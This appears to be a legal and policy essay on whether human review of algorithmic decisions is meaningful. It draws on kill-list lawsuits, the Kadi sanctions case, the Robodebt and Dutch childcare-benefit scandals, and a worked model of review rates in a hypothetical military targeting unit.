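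In *Zaidan v. Trump* (June 2018), Judge Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted for the sake of argument that the SKYNET software had listed Zaidan, but dismissed his claim for lack of standing. To find standing, she would have had to assume that everyone on the SKYNET list was also on the kill list, and Zaidan had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. He knew how the software had labelled him but could not find out what officials did with the label. Anyone who challenged a nomination to the kill list would probably have the same problem.

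His fellow plaintiff Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American reporting from rebel-held Syria, got further with his case. Kareem said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in three months of 2016, one of them by a Hellfire missile from a drone. Collyer found it plausible that he was on the list. She would not review whether officials had followed President Obama's 2013 guidance on such strikes, because it set out steps but no test a judge could apply. But she let Kareem pursue his constitutional claims, including the claim that a citizen has a right to be heard before the government decides to kill him. Most people on a target list could not make that claim, since foreigners abroad generally need substantial connections with the United States to have such rights.

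The two sides then negotiated for two months. According to a footnote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kareem v. Haspel*, the government agreed to read and consider a written submission from Kareem if it had decided to target him or was thinking of doing so. Kareem declined and asked to see the government's information first, so that he could rebut it. He had a point, and the CJEU later made the same one about explanations. Still, refusing looks like a mistake, because a list of his employers and interviews might have explained suspicious contacts even if he never learned which ones had counted against him.

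In September 2019 Collyer dismissed the rest of Kareem's case under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold information if disclosing it could endanger national security. Kareem had compared himself to a defendant facing the death penalty and proposed that lawyers with security clearance handle the evidence, as they can in criminal trials. Collyer replied that when the government prosecutes someone, it must disclose material evidence or drop the charges, but it has no such duty when someone sues it.

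The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit threw out that judgment in January 2021 and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case for lack of standing instead. The judges found in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Haspel* (2021) that five near misses in a war zone did not plausibly show that the United States had fired, or that anyone had aimed at Kareem. They considered attacks by the Syrian government's side a more likely explanation. The court did not decide whether state secrets or the political question doctrine would also have defeated his case. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit* (2021).

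No judge in these cases examined whether the evidence justified putting someone on a list. Standing was the most persistent obstacle, and it is hard to remove because the government has good reason not to tell a real militant that he is a target.

### Frozen money and the UN Ombudsperson

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had much more success contesting his place on a sanctions list. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. The CJEU annulled the EU's measure against him in September 2008 because nobody had told him the grounds for it, so he could neither defend himself nor obtain proper review by a court. The court accepted that the EU could not warn him before the first freeze, since he might have moved the money, but held that it had to give him the grounds as quickly as possible afterwards.

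The European Commission then sent Kadi a summary of reasons and kept his assets frozen. In July 2013 the CJEU ruled against the EU again, finding that none of the allegations met the required standard. At least one of the reasons needed a sufficiently solid factual basis, and the court had to be able to check the evidence even if Kadi could not see all of it.

By that time the UN had removed Kadi from its al-Qaeda list, in October 2012, after a review by an independent Ombudsperson. The Security Council created this office in 2009 to examine requests from people on the list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, questions the applicant and reports to the committee. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Security Council.

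An outsider can question secret intelligence about a suspected terrorist and get a UN sanctions listing reversed. But Kadi's removal from the list took eleven years, and he was alive to answer questions throughout. The UN Ombudsperson also depends on governments to share their intelligence. An army could adopt part of this arrangement for people who stay on a target list for months. An outsider with security clearance could review their files at regular intervals, without waiting for them to apply. Such reviews would do little for someone the army attacks within hours of nominating them as a target.

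### Speaking for someone who is absent

An officer assigned to argue that a nominated person is a civilian would resemble the security-cleared advocates used in Britain. Since the late 1990s, these advocates have represented people facing deportation on secret evidence. After reading the evidence, they generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees had to know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

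An advocate for a target would have no instructions from that person. The advocate might notice from the file that a phone had changed hands, or that two reports came from the same informant. The file is much less likely to show why a man called a militant three times in one night. An advocate could catch some errors and make officers justify the nomination, but would have to guess what the target would have said.

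The government's offer to Kareem suggests that an army could also accept written statements from anyone who feared being on a list, and read them without ever confirming a listing. Militants would send false ones, and sending a statement might reveal where the sender was. Few civilians would know that they needed to write. But a journalist or a doctor who treats wounded fighters could at least get an innocent explanation into the file.

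Hospitals and aid agencies already give armies their coordinates for lists of protected sites, which lets people at risk supply facts before an attack. The lists work only if the attackers consult them. In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The organisation had supplied the coordinates and the hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list.

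A similar register of people would be riskier. Civil defence workers could register their phones so that software would stop mistaking their habits for those of militants. But the attacking army would then have a list of emergency crews, and militants would try to add their own phones to it.

### After the death

An investigation is mainly a way to hold officials to account. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that targeted killings of civilians must be investigated, and in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) the European Court of Human Rights examined how much an investigation must do. In September 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz. The strike killed dozens of people, including two sons of Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors closed their investigation in April 2010 because the colonel had believed only insurgents were present and so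 had not intended to kill civilians.

The Grand Chamber held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths, although they occurred in Afghanistan, and had met it. The prosecutors had reliably established what happened and why the colonel believed what he did. He had been in the command centre, relying on aerial video and on an informant whom his staff had called at least seven times. A parliamentary inquiry had also exposed the strike to public scrutiny. The court did not fault the prosecutors for closing the case without hearing Hanan, who could tell them about his sons but not about the colonel's state of mind, on which their decision depended.

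An officer who relied on targeting software could offer the same defence, citing a high score instead of an informant. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap because it is difficult to convict operators for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand. With decision-support software, there is at least an officer who signed off on the decision. But if that officer honestly trusted the score, a criminal investigation may end as the one in Hanan's case did, unless it also examines the people who chose the program and the cut-off score.

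Compensation helps families materially and may acknowledge that the dead were innocent. Germany paid $5,000 to each of the families it recognised after the Kunduz strike, without accepting legal liability, and its courts later rejected claims for damages. Such payments put little pressure on officials. The claims could be more useful than the payments for correcting errors, because relatives tell the army who the dead were. The unit that runs the software could then check each claim against the score the software gave that person.

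No substitute for the right to contest a decision gives the person an answer, or a chance to respond, while it could still change the outcome. In August 2021 American officers watched Zemari Ahmadi drive around Kabul for hours and mistook him for an Islamic State bomber. Their drone killed him and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation, and his colleagues told reporters that the containers he had loaded into his car held water. He could have explained this himself if he had been asked before the strike. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake and offered the family compensation.

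## Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal as evidence on nominal sign-off

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government asked hundreds of thousands of people to explain why their benefit records did not match their tax records. It claimed debts from many who had a good explanation. In the Netherlands, the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, some after software had picked out their files. Public inquiries have since examined both scandals in far more detail than outsiders have been able to examine any military target list.

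For much of the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, nobody signed at all, while Dutch officials did look at the files their software selected. Neither is a pure case of officials signing without reading, and the two cases are useful partly because they differ in this way.

### Averaging a year's wages

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, published its report in July 2023. According to the report's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, a person's benefit for each fortnight depended by law on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated any excess over the person's declared income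 as a sign of overpayment.

Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, at 2,000 dollars a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully declares no income for those. Averaging assigns 1,000 dollars to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars while on benefit. If the benefit is 550 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the software calculates an overpayment of 450 dollars each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that comes to 5,850 dollars, and a 10 percent penalty brings it to 6,435, although she owes nothing.

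An official who checked this sum would find it correct, because 26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000. The mistake is the assumption that she earned the same amount all year, and the official would need a payslip or a call to her employer to discover it. If the employer had told the tax office that she worked only from July to December, the software would have averaged over those months and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

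### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, had compared tax and benefit records for years. Before Robodebt, it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. They sometimes used averages, but often only after the recipient agreed the figure was right.

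Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. After its online system launched fully in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about 52 times the old rate of review. Spending three hours on each case would have required 1,600 full-time staff. The government expected to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly through Robodebt, and it could not do that while paying people to check every file.

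The higher volume also brought in weaker cases. The old reviews had started with the worst discrepancies, and the commission thought those reviews had probably already recovered most of the money owed. Lowering the cut-off score for a target list similarly brings in weaker cases.

Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, describes the system as outsourcing the officers' task of clarifying records to benefit recipients. People had to document wages from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would reply online. Some logged on and confirmed their annual earnings because the total was correct, without being warned that the software would average it and produce a debt.

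Others had moved house and never saw the letter. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, explained in 2017 that the software filled in the average if someone did not reply or left gaps in their information. By 27 January that year, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

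### The staff who remained

The commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase, as quoted in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023). Staff still dealt with recipients and reviewed disputed debts, but they could do little. In January 2017 a whistle-blower said that officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence people had already supplied, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. A media statement called the claims incorrect, yet the department introduced a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation of some of the staff's concerns.

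Luke Baker, whose job was to review disputed decisions, told the commission that the basis for the debts seemed "bizarre or magical". He also said that staff had no training in reviewing decisions made by averaging, according to The Qldr's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. These reviewers had the formal role but not the information or competence that European regulators expect. Riotact (2023) quotes another employee who "stopped questioning decisions that I knew were wrong".

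Before automating the scheme, the department had already tried a version in which staff handled the cases. In 2015 it ran a pilot and then a manual programme, and staff in both raised debts from the tax data when people did not reply. The commission concluded that, on the pilot's results, 60 percent of the planned reviews could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate. This counts against the lawyer Raymond Sun's reading of the commission's report, which, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, was that a human in the loop would have prevented the harm. Officials who must apply a bad rule will produce the same bad results as software, only more slowly. Before 2015, officers had protected recipients by getting evidence from employers, and a signature at the end of the process would not have replaced that work.

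Robodebt also shows how misleading a low correction rate can be. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink’s Automated Debt Raising* reported that the share of debts reduced or cancelled after the person contacted the department had fallen from about 16 percent to about 8 percent, similar to the department's other debt programmes. Seven months later the government stopped raising debts solely on averages because it had no legal basis for doing so. The Ombudsman's figure included only the mistakes that somebody managed to prove, and an army's override rate would have the same limitation.

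### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the government would not change how it assessed income. When the Ombudsman asked about the 2014 advice two years later, officials claimed, also falsely, that Human Services had since adjusted the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the debts the system raised were accurate based on the information available, and ministers used that report to answer critics until the scheme ended.

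Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, set aside a number of debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022) reports that Karen Harfield, who ran customer compliance, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget required more interventions.

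The scheme ended in November 2019, after two recipients went to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. It had collected about 751 million dollars from about 381,000 of them. In 2020 it agreed to refund the money and cancel the outstanding debts.

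Compensation has taken longer. In June 2021 the court approved a settlement of $112 million. The judge at the time, Bernard Murphy, was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021). The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. They supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

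Beach approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to 548.5 million dollars on top of the earlier sum, including 475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Eligible claimants can take a fixed payment of 1,000 or 1,750 dollars or ask for an individual assessment. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028. The settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

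In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The Commission did not refer anyone for prosecution because key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

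### Dutch parents and the risk model

The Dutch government pays up to 96 percent of childcare costs for low-income parents who work or study. The tax office pays the benefit in advance and calculates the exact entitlement afterwards. About 583,000 households were receiving it when the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the office used data on recipients' nationality.

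From 2013 the tax office used what it called a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model in detail. One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not Dutch citizens received higher risk scores. The model was also self-learning, so its scoring could change without a programmer deciding that it should.

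Applications with high scores went to officials for manual review. They knew that the model had selected a file but could not see which facts had produced the score. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. The tax office suspended payments as soon as the model selected someone, before any official had reached a conclusion. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the selection itself could therefore be an automated decision, even if an official later reviewed the file carefully.

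Even perfectly accurate reviewers could not have removed the discrimination. Suppose 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and 10 percent of the forms in each group contain a small mistake. The model selects 500 Dutch and 1,500 non-Dutch files for review. Reviewers who make no errors will find 50 mistakes in the Dutch files and 150 in the non-Dutch files. Each finding is correct, yet three times as many non-Dutch as Dutch parents face the consequences. Training the model on those results without correcting for how the files were selected could reinforce a false association between being non-Dutch and making more mistakes.

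The consequences were severe because the tax office reclaimed the whole benefit if a signature was missing or the parents paid their own contribution late or only in part. Suppose a family had childcare costs of 15,000 euros, received 13,500 in benefit and had to pay the other 1,500 itself. If it paid 200 euros too little, it had to repay all 13,500. If an official had also labelled the parents as fraudsters, a debt above 3,000 euros led automatically to a finding of intent or gross negligence, which barred them from paying in instalments. Low-income families received the most benefit and so had the most to repay.

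A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received at least 30,000 euros, according to Amnesty International. DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) gave a lower figure that December, about 15,000 payments, and reported that thousands of people were still waiting for an assessment. By early 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims.

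The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros in November 2021. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) bases the fine on the GDPR's requirements that processing be lawful and have a proper legal basis, not on Article 22. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tax office had also kept data on the dual nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens for years after it should have deleted them.

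Some of the parents were also on a list of suspected fraudsters that the tax office used from 2013 to 2020. DutchNews (2021) reported that it contained 270,000 names, including those of children. The authority fined the ministry another 3.7 million euros for the list, according to DutchNews (2022). The list and the risk model were different systems, but it is easy to blame one for harm the other caused.

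### Separating the causes

| Cause | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Used averages wherever people had not supplied better evidence | Gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores and showed reviewers no reasons |
| Statute | Required actual fortnightly income, so it protected recipients; a 2016 amendment removed a six-year limit on recovering debts | Set strict conditions and contained no general exception for hardship |
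| Managers and ministers | Continued despite legal advice, staff complaints and tribunal decisions | Expected fraud detection to recover enough money to pay for itself |
| Courts and tribunals | Tribunal members rejected averaging, but the department ignored the wider point | The highest administrative court accepted full recovery until October 2019 |

In Robodebt, the software worked as its owners intended. Murray and colleagues point out that the algorithm was so simple that its harms were entirely predictable. It mattered mainly because it applied an unlawful method faster than staff could have. Robodebt is an extreme case of the problem that Citron's technological due process addresses.

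The Dutch risk model caused harm of its own by sending a disproportionate number of non-Dutch parents into an already harsh system, but it did not create the rule on full repayment. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of 232 families whose benefits it had stopped during an investigation of a childminding agency. Officials had begun that investigation without the model. Amnesty International does not claim that the model explains the whole scandal.

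It is harder to say how much of the Dutch harm came from the statute. For years the tax office insisted that the law obliged it to reclaim the whole benefit, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, agreed. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the office could take proportionality into account. The statute's wording had not changed, which means much of the harm came from how officials and judges had read it. A parent who appealed before that ruling could get a hearing from an independent court and still lose the whole benefit over a small shortfall.

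The Australian tribunal failed people differently. Its members often decided correctly, but the department applied each decision only to the person who had appealed. The Royal Commission recommended publishing such decisions, opening the government's algorithms to independent experts, and considering a body to audit automated decisions. None of its 57 recommendations would require a human to approve every automated decision. This approach is closer to the administrative-law position on targeting than to a personal right to human review. But Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then do more to protect individual rights than to remove the structural causes of such schemes.

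A rule against token review would have helped with part of this. It would have exposed the online phase of Robodebt immediately and forced the Dutch tax office to tell reviewers more. It would not have corrected the full-repayment rule, because an honest reviewer who found a missing signature had to report it. Nor did such a rule end either scandal. Robodebt ended because averaging breached the ordinary law on benefits. In the Netherlands the pressure came from parents, journalists and members of parliament. (The Dutch judgment against SyRI did not depend on such a rule either.)

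### Where targeting is different

In Robodebt, the department took the average as true if a recipient did not disprove it. An analyst who approves every target nomination unless the file contains evidence of innocence applies the same rule, and applies it to everyone, because a person on a target list can never reply. This reverses IHL's presumption of civilian status. A unit could repeat the presumption in its written directives and still reverse it in practice by asking analysts to look for reasons to reject a name.

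Pressure for results also carries over to military decisions, though less closely. The commission found that managers measured Robodebt's success by completed reviews and savings, much as a targeting unit might count targets. But the government collected real money from false debts, while an army gains no military advantage from bombing the wrong house. A commander therefore has more reason than a benefits manager to want accurate results, provided that someone finds out after a strike whether it hit the right target.

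In Australia, debts could be checked against records held by employers and banks, and a payslip could settle a dispute about a particular fortnight. Some of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts did owe money. When the department recalculated debts from better evidence, it found that some people owed at least as much as it had collected. An army trying to work out whether someone it killed was a fighter has less to check against. It may capture a membership list, but the absence of a name from the list proves little, and the person can no longer be questioned.

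Delay would also matter more in war. Robodebt continued for more than three years after its full launch, despite newspaper stories, tribunal decisions and complaints from thousands of people. At the pace the Israeli military reported early in the Gaza war, even a correction that took three months would come after most of the strikes it might have prevented.

The Australians who brought the class action also knew about the debts claimed against them and could compare them with their own wages. They still settled in 2021 without documents that might have changed their case, and those documents came out only through a Royal Commission with compulsory powers. A family whose relative died in an air strike might need a similar inquiry just to learn that software had scored him.

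## What the civil test would require of a targeting unit

In a hypothetical unit, software nominates 300 people a day as members of an armed group, and five reviewers, each working an eight-hour shift, decide which names go to a commander. Together they have 2,400 minutes, or 8 minutes per name, which is 24 times the 20 seconds alleged in Gaza. But suppose a proper check takes 45 minutes, because the reviewer has to read the intercepts, find out who was using the phone and look for evidence from another source. The five could then finish about 53 names a day, and the other 247 would have to wait or go through with less checking.

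The 45 minutes is an assumption, which a real unit would have to replace with a measurement. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, says that no single length of time suits every kind of case. It advises organisations to test the process with their reviewers before launch, partly to learn how much time the reviewers need. An army could run this test on closed cases.

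### How many mistakes get through

The number of people whom the unit wrongly approves each day is:

wrong approvals = nominations × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

The error rate is the share of nominations that are wrong. If it is 10 percent, 30 of the 300 people do not belong to the group. Reviewers who catch 20 percent of the mistakes remove 6 of those 30 people and approve the other 24.

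The override rate is then 6 out of 300, or 2 percent, provided the reviewers reject no correct nominations. In general, the override rate is the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewers catch, so neither can be worked out from the override rate alone. An override rate of 2 percent could also come from software that is wrong 2.5 percent of the time and reviewers who catch 80 percent of its mistakes, which would let only 1.5 wrong names through each day.

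A second hypothetical unit has better software and enough staff to check the software's output properly. Its override rate is less than half the first unit's, but its review is much better.

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations a day | 300 | 300 |
| Error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Share of errors caught | 20% | 90% |
| Override rate | 2% | 0.9% |
| Wrong approvals a day | 24 | 0.3 |

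The override rate also counts wrong rejections. If the first unit's reviewers turned down 5 percent of the 270 correct nominations as well, the rate would rise to 6.5 percent, but the same 24 wrong names would still get through. An army could publish that rate as proof of independent judgment.

A high override rate can also point to a problem with the software. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, treats frequent intervention as a sign that a system is not fit to deploy.

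### Telling the two units apart

The most direct test is to plant files on known civilians, which the Dutch authority calls mystery shopping. The authority treats the override rate only as a starting point for further investigation. With 50 planted files, the first unit would catch about 10 and the second about 45. Fifty files are enough to tell those two units apart, but not to tell a unit that catches 80 percent from one that catches 90 percent. Dividing the override rate by the share caught then gives an estimate of the error rate, which for the first unit is 2 percent divided by 20 percent, or 10 percent.

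That estimate is sound only if the planted files are as hard to judge as the real mistakes and if reviewers reject few correct names. Planting files in a live targeting system is also dangerous, because an approved one could reach a commander. The EDPS checklist allows such tests only where they harm neither individuals nor the operators' performance. The unit could use invented people and have the software block each file as soon as the reviewer has decided. But convincing files on invented people are hard to write, and reviewers who learn to recognise the fakes will do better on them than on real mistakes.

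Independent re-examination avoids that problem because it uses real nominations. The EDPS checklist gives 10 percent as an example of a sampling rate. For this unit that would be 30 files a day. At 45 minutes each, they would take 22.5 hours, so the unit would need nearly three more people. These second reviewers should not see the first reviewer's answer. Among 300 approvals, they would expect to find about 24 mistakes in the first unit and probably none in the second. The sample should also include rejections, or the unit will not learn whether its reviewers are rejecting the right people. If the second check comes before the attack, it can also save someone the first reviewer wrongly approved.

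A log of how long a reviewer spent and what evidence they opened can show that an approval was nominal without the effort of a statistical test. An example is a log showing that a reviewer approved a name after 40 seconds without opening the intercepts. A long review time is weaker evidence that the review was real, because a file can stay open for 45 minutes while the reviewer is away. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. It also rules out relying on occasional spot checks, because the decisions nobody checks remain automated.

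These tests would also give the army the evidence about its reviewers that Lazcoz and de Hert expect of civil organisations.

### What the criteria demand

A reviewer with **authority** can reject a name without suffering for it. The Dutch draft describes a Polish employment service whose staff could correct an algorithm's profiles of jobseekers. They rarely did, after a trainer warned them that the ministry would check any corrections and make them explain. A targeting unit that required written reasons only for rejections would create the same incentive, so it should require them for approvals too. The officer responsible for the number of targets should not write the reviewers' appraisals.

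The EDPS would also let operators halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault. A reviewer who found three ambulance drivers on the list in one morning could then halt the system instead of just removing three names. The EDPS checklist has two people judge high-stakes cases independently and requires a procedure for breaking ties. In targeting, IHL's presumption of civilian status suggests that this procedure should keep a name off the list if the two reviewers cannot resolve their doubt.

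**Competence** requires reviewers to know the relevant language, the armed group and the place, and enough statistics to understand what a score of 92 means. The Dutch authority asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, and the EDPS would periodically test them without it. If few people understand both the armed group and the model, the unit may need teams that combine both kinds of expertise. The unit also needs to re-examine the review procedure whenever the software changes, because earlier training may no longer fit. With monthly updates, one day of retraining in every 20 would take up 5 percent of the unit's capacity. The records should show which version of the software each reviewer had trained on.

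For **information**, the reviewer needs the underlying intelligence, its age and source, and some evidence beyond what the program used. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the legal scholar Maja Brkan's warning that a person may be unable to justify departing from a result based on complex relations among many people's data. A score built from a whole population's phone contacts is such a result. A reviewer who cannot find out what produced the score and has no other evidence has no basis for approval. The log should list the documents the reviewer opened, and the unit will need staff to retrieve any documents missing from the file.

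The Dutch authority suggests mixing in randomly chosen people the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone they review is suspect. This might work well to keep reviewers from deferring to the machine. In a targeting unit, however, it would mean reading the private messages of people against whom there is no evidence. Invented files would serve the same purpose with less intrusion.

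The **time** each review takes limits how many cases the unit can handle. The EDPS checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and rest periods for people making high-stakes or distressing decisions. At 45 minutes a case, a reviewer can complete ten in an eight-hour shift with half an hour to spare, so a sensible limit for the five reviewers is 50 a day. Reviewing all 300 would take 30 people on shift, or 60 if two had to judge each case independently. The unit would need more people to cover days off, training and the audit. It should record how many cases each reviewer handles but never set a minimum.

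The last criterion is **written grounds for disagreeing**. They might tell a reviewer to reject a name if:

- nothing apart from the score links the person to the group;
- nobody has confirmed who was using the phone;
- the person's family or work could explain the suspicious contacts, and nobody has checked; or
- the person belongs to a group that the software is known to misidentify.

No list of factors can be complete, and the Dutch draft would let reviewers add their own. The unit also needs a default for cases that reviewers do not finish. If unfinished names go forward at the end of the shift, the other rules will have little effect on a busy day. Each record should give a reason for the decision that is specific to the person named.

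### When there is no time

With five reviewers, the unit cannot meet these criteria for 300 names. If it studied the 50 doubtful cases and approved the 250 highest-scoring names with little scrutiny, those 250 approvals would count as solely automated under the reasoning the ICO has applied to recruitment, however well the unit handled the other 50. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO's 2026 work on recruitment in Britain, reports that most employers believed their software only supported decisions. In one case study, a manager read the applications marked green but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red rejections as solely automated, although a person had clicked the button.

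The ICO lets employers either make sure a person genuinely considers every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. A targeting unit has a similar choice, but the safeguards that let a rejected candidate respond would not work for someone on a target list.

The unit's first option is to accept fewer nominations. If it takes 50 a day and its reviewers then catch 80 percent of the mistakes, one wrong name gets through each day instead of 24. But the 50 would include far fewer real fighters, about 45 compared with about 270 among the 300, and some of those left out may go on to kill people. The army could reduce that harm by hiring more reviewers, or by choosing the most dangerous nominees first if it has a reliable way to identify them.

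The other option is to call the system autonomous. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which does not claim to interpret the law, similarly recommends that an organisation treat a system as though it were operating autonomously if operators rely heavily on its recommendations. An army would then have to justify the program by its tested error rate, its limits on place and time, and the judgment of the officer who switched it on. It could keep the 8-minute check, which still removes six wrong names a day, but could not present it as the decision.

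In the United States, the Department of Defense directive on autonomy requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. An army that expected its program to fail such a review could hardly fix the problem by adding a check that misses four mistakes in five. The label "autonomous weapon" may itself be contested, since Tan's 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement over what the term means. The label would not make an attack lawful, because IHL's duty to verify would still apply.

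### What armies have published

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a strategy to speed up its use of AI. One of its seven main projects develops AI agents for battle management and decision support. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy holds that "speed wins" and calls for monthly reports on how fast these projects deploy and how long their operational cycles take. If the invented unit reported only cycle times, cutting a check from 45 minutes to 8 would look like progress. Under the EDPS checklist, managers would also see the error detection rate and the override rate.

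The 2023 directive on autonomy requires realistic testing, but NOTUS's June 2026 news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The Israeli military's published procedures are closer to the civil criteria because they require a second person to approve each identification, but they don't include an override rate.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, addresses practice closer to the level of the invented unit. It identifies three different policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners and offers five draft procedures for units, because formal doctrine has not yet provided any. It also discusses decisions that must be authorised within seconds, which would leave no time for a 45-minute check.

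Civil guidance sets no quota or minimum time, but an organisation that follows it has to choose and record its own figures. An investigator can then compare them with the logs.

### Four judgments on the unit

Someone who thinks the civil reasoning applies to targeting would call most of the first unit's approvals nominal, because its reviewers cannot consider the relevant evidence in 8 minutes. The second unit is a harder case for this view because its reviewers do excellent work but approve 99.1 percent of nominations, so on one reading of SCHUFA its scores are decisions too.

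A lawyer who relies on IHL alone would first ask how much review is feasible before each attack. For a rocket crew about to fire, 8 minutes may be too long. For a man asleep at home whom the unit has watched for weeks, it is hard to see why the army could not spend 45 minutes. The lawyer would also ask what the commander knew. About 8 percent of the names the first unit approves are wrong, and a commander aware of that would need to verify further before attacking. The second unit's error rate is about 0.1 percent, which might well satisfy this lawyer even if the reviewers worked quickly.

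Supporters of administrative duties would ask for the test results before discussing minutes. They would want to know who had audited the unit, who received the findings and what error rate would lead the army to withdraw the program. A unit that had never measured any of this would fail, even if its reviewers were as good as the second unit's.

The sceptics about human review would look first at the software. If reviewers caught 40 percent of errors instead of 20, the first unit's wrong approvals would fall from 24 to 18 a day. Halving the software's error rate instead would reduce them to 12. The sceptics would also ask whether the army would run this program without reviewers. If it would refuse because 30 wrong names a day is too many, it would have to explain why 24 is acceptable.
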